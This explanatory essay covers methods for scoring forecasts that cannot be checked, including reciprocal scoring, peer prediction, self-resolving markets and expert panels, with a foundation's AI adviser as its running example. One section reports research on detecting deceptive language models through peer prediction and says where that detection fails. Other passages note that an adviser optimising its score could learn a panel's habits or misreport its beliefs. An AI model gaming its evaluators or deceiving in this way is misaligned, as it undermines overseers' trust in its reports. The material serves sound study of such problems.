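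A forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong. A person who watched a different pair of coins and updated perfectly would pass, although her forecasts would be useless for the pair in question. An adviser that ignored all the evidence and gave 30% every year would also pass, since its forecasts would show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Adding the true outcome to the end of each path would expose many such forecasters, but for the antibiotics programme that means waiting until 2041.

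## Can forecasters be scored against each other's answers?

The foundation could also ask a group of forecasters with good track records its question about 2041, and pay its adviser for coming close to their answer. Such methods, known as intersubjective scoring, all face a problem that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. He compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks are closest to the average. To win, a reader has to ignore their own taste and guess everyone else's, while everyone else does the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, quote his worry that investors devote themselves to "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", which may have little to do with what a company is worth.

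### Three forecasters and one prize

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, each wins a large prize. Otherwise they get nothing.

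A set of answers is an equilibrium if no forecaster can gain by changing only their own answer. This game has three simple equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. The organiser can't tell which one the forecasters have reached, because she doesn't know that careful work leads to 500 million.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria with a few assumptions. Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know the group contains someone like her, though they needn't know who. The prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects those who do the work to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working out the answer, 500 million, for themselves.

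One conscientious forecaster is enough here only because the prize requires unanimity. In reciprocal scoring, the method that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, the organiser divides forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna says, and people on the other team do best to say 0 too. The method therefore depends on forecasters believing that most of the other team is working hard, which is why organisers recruit people with strong track records who know that the others have them too.

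### What happens to private knowledge

Even if every forecaster works hard, scoring them against each other gives them an incentive to follow the crowd. Suppose a well-known study estimates that a policy would save 20,000 lives, while a forecaster's own research, which is equally reliable, suggests 40,000. Her honest estimate is 30,000. She expects the other forecasters' research to average 30,000 too, and their honest estimates to fall halfway between that and the study, at an average of 25,000. To match them, she should report 25,000. But if they have all made the same adjustment, she should report 22,500, and if they have allowed for that as well, she should go lower still. As the adjustments continue, the answers approach the study's estimate of 20,000, which everyone knew before doing any research.

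Forecasters who care as much about being right as about the prize would stop at about 26,700 in this example. The problem does not arise in Karger and colleagues' own model, because they assume that forecasters share no information at the start. Each forecaster's best guess of the average forecast is then her own estimate.

As a practical remedy, they suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). With a dozen people, the team size in their own policy study, it would be 28%. Someone who finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

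Cheating is easier under this method than in an ordinary tournament, since two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research. Karger and colleagues propose keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two teams.

### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts by trying it on questions that would soon resolve. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They had 1,284 participants after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers.

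The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told 423 people that the five with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They told another 428 that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told the remaining 433, the control group, that the winners would be chosen at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

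Each participant gave a median forecast and four other percentiles, so that the researchers could measure the error of the middle forecast alone (the main measure) or of all five. They put both measures on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better:

| Typical participant's error | Middle forecast | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
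| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40 for the difference) and better than no scoring (p = 0.001). On the second measure, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). The two groups spent about 44 and 41 minutes on the survey.

The lack of a significant difference is encouraging, but with standard errors of 0.05 in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of 0.1. That is about half the improvement from Brier scoring over no scoring.

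A bigger limitation is that the reciprocal group had to match a panel of superforecasters whom the researchers were rewarding for accuracy on real events less than four weeks away, so the panel had good reason to be accurate and everyone could expect it to be. For a question about 2041, the researchers couldn't reward the panel this way, because the outcome would be years away.

The participants don't seem to have studied the panel closely. On seven of the ten questions, the reciprocal group's median forecast was further from the superforecasters' than the Brier group's. Most of them probably just tried to forecast the event, as the organisers hoped. An AI adviser trained for thousands of rounds to match a panel would have more chances to learn the panel's habits.

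### Thirteen Covid policies

Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions that would never resolve. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked how many Americans would die of Covid that year as things stood. They also asked how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies or two combinations of them. The teams worked for two weeks without contacting each other, and the researchers paid each forecaster according to how close their forecasts were to the other team's medians.

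The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020. A combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order came first, saving an estimated 40,000-plus lives. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine came last, presumably because it could not have produced one in time to save many lives that year.

Nobody can check these estimates directly, so Karger and colleagues compared them with later studies of similar policies. An analysis of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of over 50 people second from last. The same analysis suggested that strict mask rules did more than closing schools and universities, which also agrees with the forecasts. The forecasters' choice of a stay-at-home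 order as the best single policy matches the later research less well, since several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the study, raises a more basic doubt. Its author had looked into the same policies and concluded that one paper was clearly the best available. Two teams of good forecasters might well both find that paper and report its results, and their agreement would then show only that they had read it.

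After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That is a small difference, but these forecasters valued their reputations and were taking part in a single two-week exercise.

### The Bayesian truth serum

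Under reciprocal scoring, people with unusual opinions have a reason to hide them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme intended to remove that reason. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted.

Suppose the foundation asks a large group of microbiologists whether they have serious doubts about the antibiotics programme. Everyone starts out believing that either 20% or 60% of the field has doubts, with equal probability. A microbiologist who has doubts treats her own opinion as a sign that doubts are widespread. She raises the probability of the 60% case to 75%, and so predicts that half of her colleagues have doubts. A colleague without doubts lowers that probability to a third, and predicts that 33%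 have doubts.

If 60% of them do have doubts, the average prediction will be about 42.5%. (Prelec averages the logarithms of the predictions, so the figures for the two answers don't add up to exactly 100%.) The scores are then

for "I have doubts": ln(60% ÷ 42.5%) = 0.34

for "I have no doubts": ln(40% ÷ 56.1%) = −0.34

The doubter doesn't know which case she is in, so she weights both by her beliefs. She expects to score 0.11 if she admits her doubts and −0.19 if she hides them. Her colleague expects 0.05 for honestly reporting no doubts and −0.28 for inventing some. Both expect to score highest by telling the truth, provided the others do too. Scoring the accuracy of the predictions separately gives people a reason to predict honestly as well.

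The scheme works because a person's opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. People who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does, even if they know they are in a minority. The argument holds only for a large group whose members started with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided.

Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* turns the same idea into a trade. People who answer yes buy an asset, and people who answer no sell it. The asset's value depends on the share of people who answer yes, and its price is the share everyone expected beforehand. In the example, the price would be 40 cents. The doubter expects the asset to be worth 50 cents, so she gains by buying, while her colleague expects it to be worth 33 cents and gains by selling.

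These schemes reward people for reporting their opinions honestly, but those opinions may still be wrong. Prelec and two colleagues later showed that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted, can sometimes correct a mistaken majority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, and the few who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and it is correct. But this method needs a minority who know the answer, and in 2026 nobody knows what the antibiotics programme will have achieved by 2041.

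### Markets that resolve themselves

The foundation could let forecasters build on each other's work instead of collecting their opinions separately. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a self-resolving market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the final forecast as if it were the truth.

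Call the final forecast r, a forecaster's report q, and the report just before it q₀. The forecaster receives

r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

This is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score from q₀ to q if the event had a probability of r. The underlying measure of how far a report is from the final forecast is cross-entropy. Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 40% earns 0.11 if the market ends at 60% and loses 0.07 if it ends at 20%.

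The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because forecasters near the end could influence their own payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example. The market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's private evidence could move her to either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster has almost no evidence of his own. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence supports 49%. If she reports 49%, he stays close to it, and she gets −0.693 under the basic cross-entropy score. If she reports 99% instead, he believes her, the final forecast is about 99%, and she gets a better score of −0.055.

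The first forecaster has little to gain from lying if enough people with independent evidence report after her, and Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. If each later forecaster has an independent test that is right 80% of the time, 21 of them are enough to keep the final forecast she expects within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the tests are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

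Because the market closes at random, no forecaster knows how many others will follow. With a 2% chance of closing after each report, an average of 50 forecasters take part. If the last ten receive the flat fee, each forecaster has an 18% chance of being among them.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, under strong assumptions. All forecasters must be perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and must agree on how to interpret every possible piece of evidence. Their pieces of evidence must be independent given the true answer, and each forecaster must add at least a minimum amount of new information. Ordinary prediction markets also need most of these assumptions to guarantee honesty.

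Lazy equilibria are still possible, but forecasters earn little in them. If everyone repeats the same number, everyone after the first forecaster earns nothing, because nobody improves on the report before theirs. The group therefore has a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, but an individual who expects the others to repeat the number still does best to repeat it. The model also leaves out the cost of doing research, which Srinivasan and colleagues identify as a question for future work.

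### Does such a market have anything to aim at?

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, is sceptical of simpler markets that pay traders according to the final price. It calls such a market a bubble because the asset has no underlying value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The researchers paid traders according to final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's accuracy isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, since the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments.

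Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams are more hopeful. They note that stock markets also pay people according to what others will pay later, yet traders still study companies' finances. The comparison is imperfect because shares, unlike contracts in a self-resolving market, can pay dividends. The two also argue that traders in such a market need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed, so they should answer it at face value.

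A 2017 experiment tested this with six participants. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters randomly split them into two markets of three traders. Traders in both markets forecast the probability that a ball drawn from an urn would be black. They received five sample draws at one-minute intervals, and each market closed at a random time after the fifth. Payments depended on the true proportion of black balls in one market and on the closing price in the other.

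The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012 compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this gap came from one round, in which the true figure was 28%. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary one at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that twenty markets are too few for statistical conclusions. Two of the six participants couldn't clearly explain how the payments differed. The instructions also stated that the closing price "represents the market's judgment" in light of the samples, which may have encouraged traders to take the question at face value. One participant said it wasn't clear what else they could do except follow the samples and assume that others were doing the same. That is a natural response when traders keep seeing fresh draws from an urn. A question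 about 2041 offers no such stream of evidence, so traders might find it easier to agree on a famous forecast or a round number.

A chain of markets would keep some connection with the real outcome. Astral Codex Ten suggests opening a market in 2095 on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100, another in 2090 on the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present, so that each trader waits only five years. For the foundation, a market in 2026 could pay out based on the 2031 price, which would depend on the 2036 price, which would depend on the result in 2041. People in 2031 will know more than people today, whereas a self-resolving market that closes next month can only collect what its members already know.

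### Manipulation

If someone pushes the price in an ordinary prediction market away from the truth, informed traders can bet against them and profit when the outcome is known. The blogger Peter McCluskey argues in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024) that a market settled on its own price loses this protection, because a manipulator who can hold the price where they want it will win money from those who bet on the truth.

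He considers Srinivasan and colleagues' design an important improvement. If 10% of the forecasters are manipulators, one of them will be last about 10% of the time, so corrupting the result reliably would require many accomplices. He still thinks it shaky to assume that the other forecasters will be truthful if they know for certain that no real outcome will ever settle the market, though even a small chance of a real resolution would help.

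One of the design's two options for partly addressing this is to average the last several forecasts, which Srinivasan and colleagues recommend when some forecasters are uninformed. Averaging makes payments less erratic, but it doesn't remove a bias. Suppose honest forecasters would end at 30% and manipulators always say 99%. If one forecaster in ten is a manipulator, the final forecast is 36.9% on average, and so is the mean of the last ten. An honest forecaster who knows this still gains by reporting too high a number, because the target is biased upward. The median of the last ten would usually change little if only one of them came from a manipulator.

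The other option is to put trusted forecasters last in the market. This would work if they deserve the trust, but the foundation would then be choosing a panel of judges and using the market to predict their verdict.

Ordinary prediction markets can have a similar weakness when traders can influence the event that settles a contract. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) model contracts whose payout depends on the price of another asset. In the model, manipulators buy the contract and then trade the asset to move its price. They profit at the expense of other traders in the prediction market, and the asset's price becomes less informative.

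### Language models as peers

Researchers have begun to use the same ideas on AI systems, where the difficulty is evaluating answers that no available judge can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction, the general name for rewarding an answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. Several language models answer a question. Another model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is

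ln(probability after reading ÷ probability before)

A scores 0.69 if reading its answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to B's answer, and −0.69 if reading it halves that probability. The reasoning is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert anticipate both the right answer and the mistakes others will make, so A can score well without giving the same answer as B.

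In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with AI judges for telling honest models from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert reading their answers, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened. Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out the answer alone and learns little from another model's answer, while a weak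 expert has to rely on it, so an honest answer helps the weak expert more and a deceptive one does it more damage.

One weakness that matters for long-range forecasts is that the method can fail when deception is common. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once two of the models were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

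Performance also varied greatly by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score better. In another comparison, replacing a half-billion-parameter expert with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the correlation between scores and correct answers from 0.19 to −0.16. Qiu and colleagues could discover this because they had the correct answers, and they advise choosing an expert by testing it on questions with known answers. The foundation could do that with short-range forecasts, but it wouldn't know whether the same expert was suitable for questions about 2041.

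### Mistakes that everyone makes

Like the method that infers judges' error rates from how often they agree, none of these schemes can detect a mistake that everyone shares.

The Covid forecasters, for example, also forecast total American deaths from the disease, besides comparing policies. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. That error was more than twice the largest effect they estimated for any policy. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Someone who had predicted either year's deaths accurately would have lost money because their answer was far from the other team's median.

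The same thing would have happened if FRI had scored the Mathematical Olympiad gold question in its 2022 tournament against the superforecasters' average of 2.3%. A forecaster who gave the same 2.3% would have had a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.23. Against the actual outcome, the first would have scored 0.95 and the second 0.25.

In a self-resolving market, a shared mistake can look like growing certainty. Suppose three forecasters all rely on the same flawed drug trial, but each treats the others' reports as independent evidence. If each thinks the trial is 80% reliable and the market opens at 50%, the first moves it to 80%, the second to 94% and the third to 98%. All three are honest, but scoring them against the final forecast rewards them for more confidence than a single trial can justify.

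More forecasters will help only if they bring different evidence. Ten AI advisers from ten companies have learned from much of the same text and would find much of the same research on antibiotics. The foundation may learn more when they disagree. If one adviser gives the programme a 30% chance of success and another gives it 60%, at least one of them has missed or misjudged something, and the foundation can ask both for their evidence before it spends the money.

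## What do forecasters predict when an expert panel will decide?

The methods in the last section collect opinions that people hold today. A panel of microbiologists reviewing the antibiotics programme in 2032 would have six more years of results, but the foundation's adviser would then be forecasting the panel's verdict instead of the programme's success. Forecasters face a milder form of this problem even on questions that look purely factual.

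### Who decides a factual question?

Traders on Polymarket had exchanged about $110 billion in 2.37 million markets by late September 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Each market has a written rule for deciding the outcome, and somebody has to apply it.

Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 shows how much can depend on that person. The electoral council, which is aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared him the winner with about 51% of the vote, against 44% for Edmundo González (GZERO Media, *Who actually won in Venezuela?*). The opposition also claimed victory. The Carter Center (2025), which had sent observers, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic and noted that the council had still not published results for individual polling stations.

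Under Polymarket's rule, the primary source was "official information from Venezuela", but a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), a blog post updated during the dispute, gives Maduro's price as 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. A day later the market, with $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to González. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency news site, reported that Polymarket had at first shown Maduro as the winner and changed the answer after a review. Metaculus, whose rule also mentioned both official results and credible sources, resolved its question to Maduro.

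Before the vote, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that González would get more votes and that the electoral council would announce a Maduro victory, and still not have known which Polymarket contract would pay. That depended on whether the people settling the market would give more weight to the council or to the press.

Those people hold a digital token issued by UMA, the system Polymarket uses for disputes. Someone first puts down a deposit and proposes an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it in time. If a challenge leads to a vote, the token holders vote in secret and then reveal their choices. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that this takes 48 to 96 hours and that voters who get the answer wrong lose some of their tokens. But UMA has no independent record of the truth, so "wrong" means different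 from the winning vote. A holder who believes the answer is yes but expects most others to vote no does best to vote no, as in Keynes's newspaper competition.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that manipulating such a vote can also be profitable. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer cost almost nothing. Someone who bought a million of them at 2 cents each would spend $20,000 and collect $1 million if the vote went that way. UMA's main protection is that corrupt votes should reduce the value of its token, but that loss isn't tied to how much an attacker can gain in a particular market.

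Liu, Yang and colleagues give the example of a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Someone proposed "yes" in March, before any qualifying agreement existed. Someone else challenged the proposal, but voters still resolved the market to yes. Liu, Yang and colleagues would let anyone who posts a deposit appeal such a vote to a trusted reviewer. Voters the reviewer found wrong would lose their stakes to the traders they had harmed.

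Augur, an older platform, has a more drastic last resort. People dispute an answer by staking Augur's own token on a different one. If a successful dispute attracts at least 2.5% of all the tokens, the platform splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer, including "invalid" for badly worded questions. Holders then have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of these versions. *Augur* (2015) argues that traders will abandon any version that got the answer wrong, leaving its tokens worthless. This gives token holders a reason to be accurate if traders can tell which answer was right, so it wouldn't help much with a question such as whether a research programme had been worth its cost.

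Disputes are rare on Polymarket. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that 558 of 140,582 events up to October 2025 (0.4%) were disputed, though these accounted for $972 million of trading. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* gives a higher figure, about 1.5% of proposed answers. More than half the challenges that Liu, Yang and colleagues examined arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified resolution date, which is easy to correct.

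The harder cases often depend on what a word means. Traders put over $200 million into a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders decided that this wasn't a suit. Traders also argued over whether the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026 counted as an invasion. That market resolved to no, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* (2026).

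A low overall rate of disputes is only partly reassuring for long-range questions. According to the blog post on the Venezuelan market, ambiguity is most likely in controversies, where a trusted answer would be most valuable, because people already agree about the easy cases. One commenter guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to change his forecast by more than ten percentage points. This is one person's impression, but many words in those questions have less settled meanings than "suit".

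### Choosing the judges in advance

A question writer can avoid some of these arguments by naming the judges. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's main market on the 2024 US election would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never agreed, it would resolve in favor of whoever took office in January. Traders were in effect forecasting three newsrooms' decisions, which almost always match the official result.

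The judges matter more when the subject is harder to observe. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000 on the bet, the first on the Long Now Foundation's registry. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

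The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Computers have already passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Forecasters have to consider how much more the judges will notice in two hours, and who the judges will be. Even a computer that was impossible to tell from a person could fail by chance. If each judge guessed at random which of the four candidates was the machine, at least two would pick the computer about 16% of the time, and it would fail.

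Some forecasters have proposed standing panels, or resolution councils, that could rule on many questions. These would be useful where a literal reading would defeat a question's purpose. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program would be able to teach itself superhuman Othello. The technology might exist by then without anyone having applied it to Othello, and a council could rule on whether such a program was possible, even if nobody had built one.

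*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses such a council to resolve many of its questions. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. Official figures may be unavailable or misleading, so the council's best estimate counts as the answer. Another is how much risk of human extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times larger than GPT-4's. According to a note on that question, using a council "defeats the point a bit" because its members might know no more than the forecasters.

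The two questions differ in whether waiting produces evidence. A council that meets in 2040 can consult years of company accounts, research papers and leaks about Chinese spending. But if the training run passes without a disaster, the council will still have little idea whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The foundation's panel is in a better position than the council is on the training run, because by 2032 it should have results from animal tests and perhaps from early trials in patients.

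An expert panel can be a single person. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Definitions of AGI vary, but the term roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

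These figures are less informative about AGI than they seem, because they also depend on how likely Bostrom is to acknowledge it. If a superforecaster who answered 1% thinks he is 80% likely to acknowledge AGI once it exists, they give AGI by 2030 a chance of at most 1.25% (1% ÷ 0.8). If they think he would be slow to commit himself, and only 20% likely to acknowledge it, their chance of AGI could be as high as 5%. For an expert who answered 9%, the same two assumptions give limits of about 11% and 45%. A single judge costs little and can't be deadlocked, but he may refuse to answer, use the term in his own way, or die before the deadline.

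### The dispute over LEAP

Larger panels also require a choice between forecasting which answer will win and forecasting how the votes will divide. This choice caused problems for FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters since summer 2025.

An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes make coffee and load dishwashers. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists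 would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. FRI's report presented the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that FRI hadn't asked for a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't imply that the candidate has a 55% probability of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out the consequences in December.

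Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The share she expects is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

FRI scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is 41%. If FRI reports that figure as a probability, it overstates her belief by eleven percentage points. The same problem arose earlier with the fallible judge, but here the cause is divided opinion on the panel instead of random mistakes.

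Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best forecast would be the median of the possible results instead of their average. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the share will be 20%, so the median is 20%.

Without knowing what forecasters think of the panel, nobody can work backwards from their answers to their beliefs. Each of these views leads to an answer of 23%:

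| Expected "rapid" vote if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" vote if it isn't | Belief that progress will be rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The top row shows when FRI's original wording would have been right. Bouchard imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard couldn't see how a forecaster was meant to express a 51% chance. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the forecaster should say 51%, even though that is about the least likely share. The expected share and the probability are the same for events that everyone can see, but AI progress is much less visible than an eruption.

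Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, citing work by Witkowski, Karger and their colleagues. He added that asking about the panel made it possible to reward accuracy. Ezra Karger of FRI gave the example of "Bob", who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob about his peers produces a forecast that researchers can score and that excludes his own fixed opinion.

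Both are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. It would be one only if the panel's vote were an unbiased substitute for the actual outcome, and FRI had no evidence that it was. The question also doesn't fully separate Bob's views on AI from his opinion of the panel. As titotal points out, a forecaster who says 50% might expect the panel to agree but be unsure about AI, or might expect the panel to vote at random however AI progresses.

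By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism applied to one of the 18 questions.

The correction can't show what the participants meant. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what FRI was asking for. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later said that he had misread it as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The average of 23% therefore probably mixes answers to two or three questions.

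Mathers's version has an advantage over the real one because asking about a majority removes the effect of divided opinion, as long as most of the panel votes for the correct answer. In the example above, "rapid" gets 90% of the vote if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, so the chance of a majority for "rapid" is exactly the forecaster's 30% chance of rapid progress. But if she expected only 45% to vote "rapid" even when it was true, her best answer would be 0%, whatever she believed about AI.

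In the spring of 2026, FRI asked LEAP members how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI again leaves out the panel in its heading for this result, which is that most experts expect AGI before 2100. Expecting AGI is different from expecting the panel to agree that it exists, though the gap should be smaller under a majority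 rule.

titotal suggests asking forecasters about both AI and the panel, to separate their beliefs about each. The foundation could ask its adviser for the chance that the programme will succeed, the chance that most of the panel will say it has, and the share of the panel that will say so if it succeeds and if it doesn't. The foundation could then check whether the answers are consistent, a kind of check that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated. But before 2041 the foundation can score only the forecasts about the panel, so an adviser that cares only about its score has no direct reason to be honest about the programme's chance of success, which is the answer the foundation most wants.

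### Reviewing a random few

Careful panels are expensive. Suppose the foundation also has 400 smaller grants, and an expert review of each would cost $5,000, or $2 million in total. It could ask its adviser to forecast the reviewers' verdict on all 400, then draw 20 at random and review only those, for $100,000. The adviser doesn't know which grants will be drawn, so any of the forecasts might be scored against a review.

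This keeps the adviser honest because, with a 5% chance of review, the expected penalty for a forecast is 5% of its expected Brier score, so the same report minimises both. The draw has to happen after the forecasts are in, and nobody with an interest in the result should be able to influence it. A public lottery number announced after the deadline would work.

Sampling, however, weakens the incentive to work hard. Suppose an afternoon's research would improve a forecast's expected score by 0.02, and the foundation pays $1,000 for each point of improvement. The research earns the forecaster an expected $20 if the grant is certain to be reviewed, but only $1 if the chance of review is 5%. To restore the incentive, the foundation would have to pay $20,000 a point on the grants it reviews. It would still save money on reviewers, but its expected payments to forecasters would be the same as if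 it reviewed every grant.

The foundation also learns less about the adviser from 20 grants than from all 400. If Brier scores on individual grants have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is about 0.013 for 400 grants and 0.056 for 20. With only 20, a gap of 0.02, like the one between superforecasters and the best AI model in FRI's earlier ForecastBench results, would be too small to detect reliably, although comparing two advisers on the same grants would remove some of the noise. The foundation could also give its largest grants a higher chance of review. It would then have to divide each score by that grant's chance of selection, so that the average still represented all 400.

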